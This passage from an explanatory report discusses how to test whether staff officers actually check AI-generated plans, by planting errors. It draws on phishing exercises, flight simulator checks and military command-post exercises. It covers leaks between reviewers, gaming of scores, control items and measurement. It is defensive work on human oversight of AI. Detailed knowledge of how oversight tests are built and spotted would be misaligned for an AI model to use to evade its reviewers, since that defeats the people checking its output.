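Approvers who find a planted error often have good reason to tell their colleagues. Pilots have shared the scripts of their simulator checks, and missile crews have shared the answers to their exams. If 20 officers in one room receive the same planted error at different times over a morning, each might catch it 25 per cent of the time alone. But if the first to catch it tells everyone who has not yet reviewed it, 17 of the 20 would catch it on average, and the tester would report a detection rate of 85 per cent.

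The phishing study gives an idea of how fast a warning could spread. About 10 per cent of the reports of an exercise arrived within five minutes of the email, 20 per cent within 15 minutes, and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker sent the same email to 100 employees at once, between 8 and 25 would report it, very probably with at least one report within five minutes. If an exercise went to everyone at nine o'clock, by half past nine it would be measuring how well employees pass on warnings. Lain and colleagues avoided this by sending each email to different employees at different times.

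When reviewers warn each other about errors, they spoil the measurement but can help the work. In the last five months of the study, employees' reports pointed to 252 large phishing campaigns, with 28,830 emails, that the company could have blocked soon after they started. An AI system that uses Monday's bridge limit in one draft will probably use it in the draft for every other convoy that crosses the bridge, so the commander wants the first officer who notices to tell the rest. A warning to check Tuesday's engineering report is useful even if a planted error prompted it, but a warning that the tester planted an error in the third convoy's draft helps only the officer who would have missed it.

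Reports of a planted error can also spread too far. The company had planned another exercise, imitating a fraudulent message from its chief executive, but cancelled it because it confused staff. In a headquarters, an officer who catches a planted error in a bridge limit might ring the engineers, who might tell other units that the AI is using bad data. The tester must be able to correct such a rumour within minutes, which limits how long the test can stay secret.

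The tester can avoid most of the distortion by giving each officer a different error, or the same one at widely different times. The tester can also check the results for signs of a leak. If 40 per cent of officers catch an error in its first week and 80 per cent catch it in its tenth, but still only 40 per cent catch new errors of the same kind, someone has probably told officers about the first error.

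### Working to the score

Companies that pay people online to label pictures or text often hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones, and drop workers who get too many of them wrong. A worker paid per answer can earn the most by finding the hidden questions, answering those carefully, and rushing through the rest.

Hidden questions are hard to keep secret because someone has to prepare an answer for each, so there are few of them and they repeat. Suppose a company has 100 hidden questions, and each batch of work contains two of them, chosen at random, and 18 ordinary pictures that no other worker will see. A worker who finishes 50 batches will see about 26 of the hidden questions more than once, and no ordinary picture twice. Five such workers who pool their records will identify about 96 of the 100. The company can slow this down by adding new questions, but workers can keep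 updating their records.

Clear answers can also reveal which items are planted. A company can't fairly reject a worker over a blurred picture that might be a fox or a dog, so it tends to use obvious dogs for its hidden test questions. Similarly, if a tester plants only errors that every experienced colleague rejects for the same reason, officers could learn to look for indisputable errors and approve anything merely doubtful.

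Someone can also aim for a good score without identifying any test items. An employee who never clicks a link in any email will have a perfect record on an exercise that counts clicks. The employees in the phishing study left about 94 per cent of the exercises unclicked but reported only 9 per cent, and the company didn't record whether they had opened the rest. Many employees may not have noticed anything wrong.

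Reviewers scored only on the errors they catch can raise their scores most easily by rejecting more drafts. If the headquarters starts to publish scores, Reviewer B from the earlier example may begin to reject on weaker suspicion. B could then catch 86 per cent of errors instead of 70, but would also send back about 27 sound drafts a day instead of 10. If a planner needs ten minutes to recheck each one, the 17 or so extra drafts would take nearly three hours of planning time a day.

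In the phishing study, software made over-reporting manageable. Of 7,191 reported emails that weren't exercises, 49 per cent were harmless and another 33 per cent were spam or unwanted newsletters. The software sorted most of them, which left the company's IT staff about 1.5 emails a day to judge. Lain and colleagues therefore thought that employees could report anything that looked doubtful. A headquarters has no comparable software for plans. If it had software that could reliably tell sound plans from flawed ones, it would want to run it before the officers saw the drafts.

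Whether rejecting too many plans helps the work depends on how much worse a bad plan is than a delayed one. Trying to spot the hidden test questions helps only the worker. Pressure to score well can also turn people against the test. Bassetti found that introducing projected weapon images at an Italian airport had unplanned effects that could increase workers' resistance.

### Announcing the tests without their timing

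Airports, the hospital and the phishing company all told people about the programme but not which items were tests. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also controls who knows about its covert tests beforehand. According to TSA's *Covert Testing*, agents alert the local police on the morning of a test for safety reasons, but local TSA managers learn of it only after it has started. Afterwards, the agents tell the screening officers about the tests and discuss the results with them.

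A headquarters could copy this by having software choose at random which drafts to alter and telling only the tester and whoever stops the altered plans from being carried out. It would be better not to tell the officer's direct superior, who would have a reason to warn the officer because the test scores the superior's unit.

### Renewing the errors

Transportation Security Administration testers start again with harder tests once officers begin to discover their methods consistently, according to a later version of the agency's *Covert Testing*. This keeps officers from becoming complacent, but testers can then track officers' performance over time only if they hold back some older tests that few officers have seen.

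Airports can use officers' scores to decide which images to replace, and CASRA's newsletter *Science & Security* (2018) introduces software that helps with this. But a high catch rate can mean either that an image was always easy or that officers have learned to recognise it. Testers can tell which by comparing officers who are seeing the image for the first time with officers who have seen it before. An image that only the second group finds easy may still be a good test for newcomers.

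Copying the AI's own past mistakes makes planted errors more realistic, but officers may remember a mistake that caused trouble or have heard about it in a briefing. The tester should therefore keep the type of mistake and change the road, the unit and the numbers. The list of past mistakes also includes only those that someone found. If officers have never noticed that the AI leaves out options, the tester will have no past case of a missing option to copy, and the scores will look good because the test omits a kind of error that officers miss.

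### Delaying the feedback

Telling officers at once that they have missed an error helps them learn, and it seems to have helped keep sonar operators alert. But it also shows them what planted errors look like and when the test is over. In the weekly schedule above, an officer who doesn't learn the result until Friday can't be sure on Tuesday that the test is over.

The phishing study doesn't fairly test whether praise makes employees report more emails. Employees who learned that they had correctly reported a bad email did report more than others, but Lain and colleagues counted people as praised only if they had reported at least one bad email, and moved those who had reported only harmless ones into the comparison group. Someone who reports ten emails is more likely to include a bad one than someone who reports one, so the praised group would have contained more of the keen reporters even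 if praise did nothing.

An organisation could delay the feedback and also hide which errors were planted. Every Friday, each officer would receive a list of the flaws they had approved that week. The list would mix planted errors with the AI's own mistakes that an auditor had found, without labelling which were which. Officers would learn what they tend to miss but not what planted errors look like. They would also have to take every flaw seriously, since any of them could have reached a unit. This works only if auditors find enough real mistakes, and someone must still correct any real plan immediately.

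### Sound controls that look like tests

If the tester edits only the drafts that will contain an error, an officer can identify flawed drafts by traces of editing. To prevent this, the tester can also edit some drafts without making them wrong, for example by replacing a correct stock figure with the same figure from another correct source. An officer who rejects drafts because they look edited will then reject these too, and the tester will see this as a higher false alarm rate.

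Half of the prepared hold-baggage images in Hofer and Schwaninger's study showed bags without a bomb, so a screener who recognised an image as prepared still had to look for a bomb. The phishing company could have done the same by adding its warning to some harmless emails. Sound controls, which are prepared items with no error in them, also deal with over-rejection, provided that the headquarters publishes d′ or both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. They don't stop officers from warning each other, and they take time to review. With one control for every planted error, an officer spends as much time on controls as on planted errors, and reviewing the controls catches no errors.

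### Comparing the scores with an independent test

None of these designs shows whether officers have adapted anyway. The headquarters needs a separate measure for that, one officers haven't had the chance to learn. Buser and colleagues argue that projected images shouldn't replace covert tests, partly because covert tests remind screeners that real threats exist and also cover hand searches and pat-downs. The headquarters could ask a second tester, who has never seen the library, to plant a few errors in a different way. It could also audit a sample of approved drafts for the AI's own mistakes, which officers can't recognise as planted.

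The commander should compare how the two catch rates change over time. Suppose the catch rate for the regular planted errors rises from 70 to 85 per cent in a year, while the rate for the second tester's errors rises from 55 to 57. The first gain is 13 points larger than the second. With 300 officers and one error each in every round, the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points, so the officers have probably learned more about the test than about checking plans. With 100 officers, the margin would be about 18 points, and the commander couldn't tell whether the officers had adapted.

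## Scripted failures in flight simulators

Airlines test how pilots handle emergencies almost entirely with planted failures. An examiner can't shut down an engine with passengers on board, so pilots regularly go to a simulator, where the examiner can safely fail engines, speed indicators and autopilots. The pilots know that failures are coming, so a simulator check is an alerted test and reveals little about how closely they watch their instruments on an ordinary flight.

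### Separate manoeuvres and whole flights

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, lets airlines replace its standard training rules with a programme they design themselves. These airlines follow the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017), under which pilots take two main tests in the simulator. One is a manoeuvre check, a series of separate exercises such as an instrument landing with one engine out. Pilots know roughly which exercises to expect. A pilot qualifying on a new aircraft may repeat one exercise twice, or two exercises once each, but gets no coaching between attempts.

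The other test, called a line operational evaluation, is a whole simulated flight with a full crew. It runs in real time, with paperwork, radio calls, interruptions and quiet stretches. The examiner plays the air traffic controllers and the cabin crew, and otherwise acts as if not there. Failures occur without warning, and the crew has to deal with the consequences.

The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Line-Operational Simulations* (2015) includes a sample flight in winter weather. An engine may fail to start properly at the gate, which the crew can fix by trying again. Later, during cruise, an engine has a severe compressor stall, in which the airflow inside it breaks down. No checklist fixes that, so the crew has to choose an airport, descend and land on the remaining engine.

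Designers build a scripted simulator flight from "event sets". Each has a trigger, such as an engine failure, and often a distractor that draws the crew's attention away from it. Testers of AI approvals could use distractors too, since laboratory studies found that people miss automation failures mainly when they have other work. The FAA also advises against filling a flight with small faults, because a problem at the gate, another at engine start and a third on the taxiway remind the crew that they are in a simulator.

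Examiners score more than whether the aircraft lands safely. On the FAA's sample five-point scale, pilots get a 1 or 2 if they deviate from the standard without noticing or correcting it, and a 3 or 4 if they notice and correct most or all of their deviations. To make the grades less subjective, examiners record specific acts, such as whether the copilot reported the aircraft's weight and balance at the right time, rather than grading "communication" in general.

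A crew fails the whole flight if it handles more than a quarter of the event sets badly, or does anything that would have destroyed the aircraft. Otherwise, it may repeat the sets it handled badly at the end, after hearing what went wrong but without practising. With eight event sets, that allows up to two repeats. Suppose a crew handles each set well 70 per cent of the time, including on a repeat. It would pass about one time in three, while a crew that handles each set well 90 per cent of the time would pass about nine times in ten. One flight therefore separates good crews from weaker ones only roughly, about as well as ten planted errors separate staff officers. The weaker crew's real chance of passing is probably higher, because it knows what to expect on the repeat.

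### The same failure in an unfamiliar form

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested whether pilots who handle a failure well in a check can also handle it when it occurs in a different way. The question arose from several well-known accidents in which pilots had not applied skills they had learned in training. Casner was a research psychologist at NASA, and Geven and Williams were airline pilots, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015).

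Eighteen Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a simulator in which they met failures that airlines must regularly train and test: stalls (in which the wing loses lift), sudden changes of wind near the ground, and engine failures on take-off. They met the failures both in the form they knew from training and in less predictable circumstances, closer to what might happen on a real flight. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar form, but when the failures came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely from pilot to pilot.

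Casner and colleagues concluded that airline training may produce memorised responses that carry over only modestly to other situations. A pilot who knows that a stall is next on the list only has to recover from it, but on a real flight the pilot must first recognise the stall. Similarly, a staff officer who is told that a draft contains one flaw no longer has to suspect that something is wrong.

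The same pilots flew both the familiar and unfamiliar versions, so differences in skill between pilots can't explain the gap. The unfamiliar versions may still have been harder even without the surprise, and 18 pilots of one aircraft type are a small sample. However, the drop on a real flight could be larger than the one Casner measured. The FAA notes that many pilots in simulators are "hypervigilant in their search for cues" and fully expect events that would surprise them on a real flight.

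In a later simulator experiment, pilots who had trained on unpredictable and varied scenarios applied their skills to an unexpected situation better than pilots whose training had been predictable. The two groups did not differ significantly on the control tests, so an airline that gave only those tests would have seen no clear benefit from the varied training.

A headquarters can measure the same gap by planting one type of flaw in two forms. Suppose the officers have taken a class in which an AI draft relied on an outdated bridge limit. The tester first checks that colleagues who never took the class find another outdated bridge limit and an outdated barge timetable equally hard to catch, then gives some of the officers the bridge limit and the rest the timetable. If the officers catch 80 per cent of the bridge limits and 45 per cent of the timetables, the class has taught them to check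 bridge limits. A commander who saw only the 80 per cent would think they had learned to check whether information is current.

### The first attempt

Practice in the simulator refreshes skills, so a grade given at the end of a session overstates what the pilot could do on arrival. The FAA addresses this with "first-look" manoeuvres, in which pilots are likely to lose proficiency because they seldom practise them. The airline must not brief the crew on these manoeuvres beforehand, and the examiner grades the first attempt, before any practice. A pilot who does badly faces no penalty but has to train on the manoeuvre until proficient.

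Airlines use these grades mainly to learn how well their crews as a whole retain skills between sessions, and they assess individuals in other tests. This makes sense because a few trials reveal little about one person. A headquarters could similarly give officers a few flawed drafts to check at the start of each class, before the instructor mentions errors. The officers would still know they were in a class, so the results would measure what they had retained since the last one, not how they check drafts at their desks.

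### A captain who stops flying

In aviation, the closest parallel to approving an AI's recommendation is a copilot monitoring a captain. The captain is usually right, the copilot can check the captain's decisions against the instruments, and no alarm sounds when a decision is bad.

Airlines took an interest in this because pilots sometimes fall ill in flight. In 1966, a pilot had a heart attack while landing at Ardmore, Oklahoma, and more than 80 people died. Time magazine counted at least 17 other cases in ten years in which aircrew illness caused less serious trouble. A captain who slumps over the controls is obviously ill, but one who is confused or barely conscious may still look normal. Doctors call the second condition subtle incapacitation.

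In the early 1970s, Harper, Kidera and Cullen, doctors who worked with United Airlines, tested whether copilots would notice that their captain was incapacitated. During simulated landings in poor weather, captains pretended to be incapacitated, without warning, at a set point in the final approach. In about a quarter of the flights, the aircraft hit the ground because the copilot didn't take over. Later accounts usually quote this figure without the number of flights, so its margin of error is unclear.

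A crash also doesn't show why the copilot failed to prevent it. *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots* (Besco, 1990) divides the copilot's task into six steps: detecting that something is off, describing it, judging how dangerous it is, choosing how to intervene, intervening, and finally taking over the aircraft. A copilot who never noticed the problem failed at the first step, while one who twice called out the wrong altitude and then did nothing more noticed it but never took control. Similarly, when an officer approves a flawed draft, testers can't tell from the approval alone whether the officer missed the error or noticed it and didn't act, and the two failures need different remedies.

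Besco, a psychologist and retired American Airlines captain, thought fear explained much of the silence. A copilot who takes the controls from a healthy captain may damage their career. An AI system can't punish an officer for rejecting its draft, so this pressure should be weaker in a headquarters, unless a superior wants the drafts approved quickly. But copilots have a stronger reason to speak up, since on a real flight they would die in the crash too. The one-in-four figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many officers would approve a bad AI plan. The experiment does show that trained professionals can follow a trusted source into an obvious disaster, even with the evidence in front of them.

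Besco recommended that crews hold a detailed briefing just before each critical phase, such as the landing, so that the copilot has a standard to judge the captain against. An officer at a headquarters could similarly write down what any acceptable fuel plan must achieve, such as 80,000 litres by 18:00 on Wednesday, before opening the AI's draft. This takes less time than working out a separate plan, and would help the officer catch a draft that missed the deadline.

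His other recommendation was firm support from management. For more than 25 years, American Airlines' manual had required copilots to tell the captain at once if they thought the aircraft was in danger. The captain could ignore the advice but couldn't order the copilot to stop giving it. Under a similar rule, an officer would have to report any doubt about a draft, even if a superior had overruled the same doubt several times.

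Airlines later made simulated incapacitation part of ordinary checks, which produced far more data. According to the *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine*, published by the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the medical director of a major British airline reported in 1984 on more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations that the airline had simulated at critical phases of flight during routine competency checks. The manual concludes that training pilots for such events can virtually eliminate the risk when an aircraft has more than one pilot. That may be right for a pilot's physical collapse, which crews can learn to recognise from a few signs and answer with a fixed drill. Flaws in AI plans take many more forms, and officers would have no single drill for them.

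Some airlines now use deliberate mistakes to give pilots practice in monitoring each other. Evidence-based training bases simulator sessions on data about what goes wrong in real flights. ICAO's *Manual of Evidence-based Training* (2013 edition, replaced in 2026) allows an instructor to sit in a pilot's seat and make errors on purpose, such as giving the autopilot the wrong altitude, until the other pilot steps in. This plants an error in a trusted colleague's work, but a pilot who sees an instructor in the next seat has good reason to watch closely.

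### Keeping pilots from learning the script

Pilots due for a check next week will ask colleagues who have just taken it what was in it. American pilots call these tips "gouge". If pilots hear that this year's check has an engine failure just after take-off, the examiner will again be scoring a familiar exercise, even though the airline meant the failure as a surprise.

The FAA asks airlines to change their scenarios at least once a year and says that pilots should not normally fly an identical one twice. It also suggests that examiners vary existing scenarios, for example by changing the departure airport on the spot or choosing one of three electrical failures for the cruise. Pilots may know all three failures, but not which one they will get.

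A more elaborate method uses two complete flights, A and B, divided into parts so that the aircraft is in the same state at the end of each part in both flights. The examiner can then switch between flights at the end of any part. One crew might get part one from A and part two from B, and the next crew the reverse. With six parts, two flights yield 64 combinations, and the examiner has to learn only two scripts.

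The 64 combinations contain only 12 different parts. If the examiner mixes them at random, then on average a pilot who has talked to one colleague will have heard of half the parts in their own test, and one who has talked to five will have heard of about 97 per cent. But the pilot still doesn't know which of the two versions of each part will come up, and so has to recognise the failure when it appears. Mixing therefore still tests some of the recognition that the familiar exercise in Casner's experiment left out. To see how pilots react to a failure that none of them has heard of, the airline has to keep writing new ones.

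Variation also makes a test less fair, since one crew may get a harder flight than another. To limit this, airlines rate each event for difficulty. One airline's five-point scale gives a 5 to wind shear or a landing on water, a 4 to a pilot becoming incapacitated, a 3 to an unreliable speed indicator and a 1 to an automatic landing with both engines working. Test designers add up the ratings and swap events until the total falls in an agreed range, such as 35 to 45.

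Adding up ratings is a crude way to balance tests. Eight events rated 5 and twenty events rated 2 both total 40, but a crew that copes with twenty nuisances might not cope with eight emergencies. A headquarters can balance its tests better by using the catch rates it has recorded for each planted error.

At least two crews should fly each new scenario before an airline uses it. The FAA reports that these crews quite often disagree with the experts about which behaviours matter in each part of the flight. The designers then revise the scenario before training the examiners. Testers who write planted errors at a desk should expect similar surprises when they first watch officers handle those errors.

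### Observing ordinary flights

Airlines use data from real flights, rather than the simulator, to learn how crews behave when nothing is supposed to go wrong. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, a trained observer rides in the cockpit of a scheduled flight and records the difficulties the crew meets and how it handles them. The airline keeps the data confidential, and the crew can't fail the audit. Many airlines also analyse the flight data that aircraft record automatically, which covers flights with no observer on board.

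Captains also have to pass line checks, in which an evaluator assesses them on a real flight. Under the FAA's programme, an airline can ask to make these checks random and unannounced. Each captain must then have at least one every 24 months, and the number of checks each year must be at least half the number of captains. The crew doesn't know the date in advance but can see the evaluator in the cockpit, so even an unannounced check doesn't show how the crew would fly unwatched.

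| Test | Where | What the crew knows beforehand | What happens after a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre check | Simulator | Roughly which exercises to expect | Repeats, then more training |
| First-look manoeuvre | Simulator | That there is a session, but not this exercise | Training, with no penalty |
| Line operational evaluation | Simulator | That something will go wrong, but not what | Retraining and a new evaluation |
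| Random line check | Real flight | Nothing until the evaluator appears | No flying until retrained |
| Line Operations Safety Audit | Real flight | That an observer is on board | Nothing for the individual pilot |

An observer on a hundred flights will see many small mistakes, such as a wrong radio frequency or a missed callout, and can record how many the crews correct on their own. This gives a detection rate for real errors, which no simulator provides. But the observer will probably never see an engine fail, so the observations can't show whether a crew would cope with an engine failure.

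Under the FAA's approach, each airline rates every task by how dangerous a bad performance would be and whether pilots perform it often enough in normal flying to stay proficient. Pilots train or test on dangerous, rarely performed tasks every evaluation period, which is initially 12 months. For tasks they perform all the time, the airline only needs to check a sample. A headquarters could sort the flaws in AI drafts the same way. Officers who correct wrong sums every day need no exercise for them, and an audit of approved drafts will show how many they miss. A draft that omits the only workable road may come up once a year, so officers should practise on planted ones, in an exercise where no real convoy depends on the draft.

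Observation can also show where to plant the errors. According to the FAA, Line Operations Safety Audits show that crews deal with 40 per cent of a flight's risks before take-off, so airlines shouldn't skip that phase to save simulator time. Someone who sits with staff officers for a few days may find that most trouble starts in the handover between shifts, or when a new order arrives after the AI has finished its draft. Errors planted at those points would test what the officers struggle with.

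Observing an officer is harder than observing a pilot. An expert in the cockpit can see at once that the aircraft is at the wrong altitude, but someone watching an officer approve a fuel plan would have to check the plan independently to know whether it is sound.

Planted errors can test people during ordinary work without their knowing it, which neither a simulator nor an observer can do. An airline has no safe way to fail an engine on a scheduled flight to test an unsuspecting crew. A headquarters can put a wrong bridge limit into an ordinary draft and leave the officer to review it unobserved, provided that someone can reliably stop the plan before a truck leaves. Without that safeguard, the tester, like a flight examiner, can only test people who know they are being tested, and the score will describe officers who are expecting trouble.

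## Planted information in military staff exercises

Armed forces already run exercises in which they can plant errors in AI recommendations without putting a real convoy at risk. In a command-post exercise, a commander and staff work through an operation with their usual maps, phones and software, while the troops, the enemy and the neighbouring units exist only on paper or in a computer simulation. The people running the exercise make up nearly all the information the staff receives, so adding a wrong AI recommendation takes little extra work.

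### How an exercise runs

Planners start by writing a list of events, known in US joint exercises as the master scenario events list. Each entry, or inject, gives a time, a sender, a recipient, a means of delivery such as a phone call or a map symbol, the content, and the action planners expect from the staff. For example, a battalion might report at 09:20 that a bridge has collapsed, and planners might expect the staff to reroute traffic and warn the division.

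A control cell works through the list of planned injects, delaying, skipping or adding some depending on what the staff does. Role players answer for everyone outside the headquarters, including the division above it and the battalions below, and another group plays the enemy. Observers sit among the staff and write down who did what and when. In the review afterwards, the observers and the staff compare what should have happened with what did happen and try to explain any differences.

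The control cell decides what is true in the exercise. It knows where every enemy unit is because it put them there, so it can tell whether a plan is sound without auditing it.

### Turning an inject into an AI error

To test whether a staff checks its AI, the control cell has to give the staff correct reports and then have the AI's recommendation ignore or misuse them. A false report doesn't test this, because a staff that believes a scout's planted report of 20 tanks where there are 5 has trusted the scout rather than the AI. The test takes at least two entries on the exercise's list of planned events, one that delivers the correct report to some desk and one that delivers the flawed recommendation. Planners should add a third for what the control cell does if nobody objects.

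Controllers can write the flawed recommendation themselves and send it under the AI's name, but an officer who asks the real AI a follow-up question may get the right answer and discover the test. Controllers can instead withhold one report from the AI but still deliver it to the staff. The AI then makes the mistake itself, in its usual style, and will probably repeat it when questioned. Because a language model can answer differently each time, controllers should run it on the same data several times beforehand to see how often it makes the mistake.

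Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that, in experiments with theatre army staff officers at the US Army War College, language models could not reliably calculate, reason about geography, or retain anything beyond the amount of text they can take in at once. A control cell could therefore plant similar errors, such as a wrong total, a route that crosses a river where there is no bridge, or a third-day plan that fails to account for an order given on the first day.

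### A stale track

Military software often combines reports from drones, radars and patrols into one map. Each symbol on the map is a track, which gives an object's position, identity and time of last sighting. A track goes stale when the object moves and nobody updates the symbol.

On the second morning of a hypothetical exercise, the AI recommends at 06:00 that a fuel convoy go up the north road at 08:00. The stated reason is that the nearest enemy rocket battery is in a wood 27 kilometres from the road and its rockets reach only 20 kilometres. In fact, the battery has moved to a quarry 9 kilometres from the road. The event list looks like this.

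| Time | Inject | Where the staff can find it |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | A drone sees the battery in the wood | The fused map |
| 04:30 | Another drone finds the wood empty | The intelligence cell's log |
| 05:05 | A radar traces a rocket launch to the quarry | The artillery cell's log |
| 05:40 | A neighbouring brigade mentions rocket trucks near the quarry | A message to the liaison officer |
| 06:00 | The AI recommends the north road | The commander's and planners' screens |
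| 07:15 | The commander must decide | |

The staff can find the error in several ways. Anyone who clicks on the track will see that the sighting is almost four hours old, and will doubt it if they know that rocket batteries usually move soon after firing. They can then confirm the error in the logs in a few minutes. An officer could also ring the neighbouring brigade, played by someone with a script, or ask for a new drone flight. To make the test harder, the controllers can remove every clue except the radar report, after checking that experienced colleagues can still find the error.

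The exercise also needs a sound recommendation as a control. On the same morning, the AI could recommend a route based on a six-hour-old sighting of an enemy fuel depot that hasn't moved. An officer who rejects every plan that relies on an old sighting would catch the error about the battery but wrongly reject the depot plan.

If nobody objects, the control cell can let the convoy leave and report rockets landing on it at 08:25. A tester in a live headquarters would have to stop the plan, but in an exercise the staff can see the result of its mistake. Observers can also count late catches, such as an officer turning the convoy round at 08:10. However, losing the fuel may ruin the rest of the script. If the brigade needs it for an attack the next day, the controllers will have to give it back, which the staff will notice.

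### Whether the staff or the commander caught it

The commander approves the plan, but a dozen other people could have noticed the problem, so the observers should score the staff and the commander separately.

| What happened before 07:15 | Staff | Commander |
|---|---|---|
| The intelligence officer says that the battery has moved, and the commander picks another road | Caught | Not tested |
| Nobody mentions the battery, and the commander asks how old the sighting is | Missed | Caught |
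| The staff warns the commander, who sends the convoy anyway | Caught | Overruled the staff; ask why |
| An analyst corrects the map but doesn't tell the planners, and the commander approves the plan | Noticed but not passed on | Missed |

The staff catches the error when someone tells a person who can delay the plan that the battery isn't where the AI puts it. The analyst in the last row did the checking well, but the convoy still drove into range. Software logs would show only that someone had updated the map, so observers need to record who first mentioned the battery, to whom and in what words, what the listener did, and when the commander heard.

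The test requires an observer with each cell and one near the commander. An observer who walks over to the intelligence desk at 05:55 with an open notebook reveals the test, so observers should stay at the same desks and take notes all day. Ideally, they should not know which recommendations are flawed.

A good staff will catch most errors before they reach the commander, so the exercise will show little about how carefully the commander checks. To test the commander directly, the control cell can let the staff review a sound plan and then, with the chief of staff's agreement, change a battery's position in the final briefing. Nobody else is then likely to catch the error first.

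AI may also leave fewer people on a staff to notice planted information. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College that compared a staff of 14 students with two students who had AI agents. Both teams did mission analysis, the planning step in which a staff works out what its orders require. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of spotting the stale track and speaking up, independently of the others, a staff of 14 catches it 77 per cent of the time and a staff of two 19 per cent. The real gap is probably smaller, because colleagues tend to miss the same things and to assume that someone else has checked. But the gap might not show up in a trial that compares only the speed and quality of the two teams' work.

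A headquarters that meets the stale track once produces one result, however many people were in the room. Even ten brigades in a year would show as little about brigades in general as ten planted errors show about one officer. Commanders should therefore use a single exercise to teach that staff, not to measure it.

### The Air Force's trials of AI-generated plans

The US Air Force ran three experiments in 2025 in which battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, used AI to prepare decisions. It called them Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the first, new AI tools made a command staff's decision-making seven times as fast, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. In May 2026, the Air Force combined tools for the tasks from all three experiments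 in a larger trial called MASH.

| Trial | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: choosing a weapon for a target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3: planning a whole course of action | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute; 97% of the best tool's plans viable |
| MASH: all three tasks in sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time |

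The figures for DASH 2 come from Major General Robert Claude's interview with The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, instead reports that the machines generated 30 times as many options as people, with about the same accuracy. The MASH figures come from one captain's description of his team's work. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that analysis of the MASH data was still under way.

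None of these accounts mentions a planted fault. The organisers scored what the software produced and how fast people worked with it. They also watched for hallucinations (made-up or irrelevant output) in DASH 3 and saw none, Deb Henley wrote in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article from the Air Force unit that hosted the trial. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

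The 97 per cent figure is for the best tool, while the 48 per cent figure covers the people's plans in general, so the comparison favours the AI. Even so, an operator who approved everything the best tool produced would have had fewer unworkable plans than one who worked alone. A planted error would be needed to find out whether that operator was reading the plans.

Operators in DASH 2 could not have checked every solution. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, an operator would need nearly 17 hours to look at one company's output from that hour. Operators instead choose from a short list, so a test should plant errors in the options at the top of that list.

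Claude described how the tools would match an infrared-guided weapon to a target without considering that cloud would blind the sensor. This would make a good planted error because the AI really makes it and an operator can catch it by checking the weather report. The organisers of DASH 3 could also create such errors easily. The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so people announced its effects by hand, for example by declaring an airfield closed, which exercise staff call white carding. If a tool doesn't receive the card, its next plan may send aircraft to the closed airfield, and the organisers can count how many operators notice.

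MASH came closer to testing whether people check. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports that the airmen and Space Force personnel had orders to stress-test the AI's logic and report its limitations to developers sitting behind them. But this made it an alerted test, and operators told to find faults in new software look harder than operators trying to get tasks done. The trial also linked three tools from different developers, so that each used the previous tool's output. A stale track in the first tool could therefore reach the operator as a complete, carefully timed plan, with refuelling aircraft and jamming support, for a target that had already left. Organisers could plant an error at each stage to find out whether operators trace a plan back to its source.

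Army units are also using AI in large exercises. Three officers describe, for the Modern War Institute at West Point, how their brigade's staff talked through a plan for 20 minutes at a training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana, while software transcribed the discussion. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order. In a similar exercise, a controller could change one time or place between the transcript and the draft. The staff would have heard the correct one, so the test would show whether they reread an order that they believe they already know.

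### Bad advice, planted and unplanted

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave future officers wrong AI advice, though in a survey and not a staff exercise. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten aircraft. Some cadets got no advice. The others received randomly chosen advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was wrong in half of its versions, and could then change their answers. To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues counted only the easier aircraft, which participants could identify by comparing them with a guide.

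The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. The cadets changed their answers roughly six-tenths as often, whether by the rates in the paper's summary tables (14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public) or by those in its text (6.5 and 11.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason.

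Skill may explain part of the difference. In five practice rounds without advice, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, which is close to chance. People who can identify the aircraft themselves have good reason to ignore advice that contradicts their answer. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5 per cent) as when they read that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, which is reasonable in general, but in this experiment the well-tested adviser was as likely to be wrong as the other. Officers in a headquarters might also catch fewer planted errors after a briefing on how thoroughly the AI had been tested.

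Wilcox and Metcalf saw a team follow an AI plan containing an error that nobody had planted. In a war game at the Army War College in July 2025, the team asked for a plan from Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the players realised this only half an hour into the game. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the mistake.

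Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. It comes from one mistake by one team, and no one can say how often a staff without AI would have overlooked the same limits. But the college could now give the flawed, realistic plan to later teams, presented as the AI's work or a colleague's, and count how many teams object before play begins. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend breaking AI models in training, so that planners see the models' limits before using them in operations.

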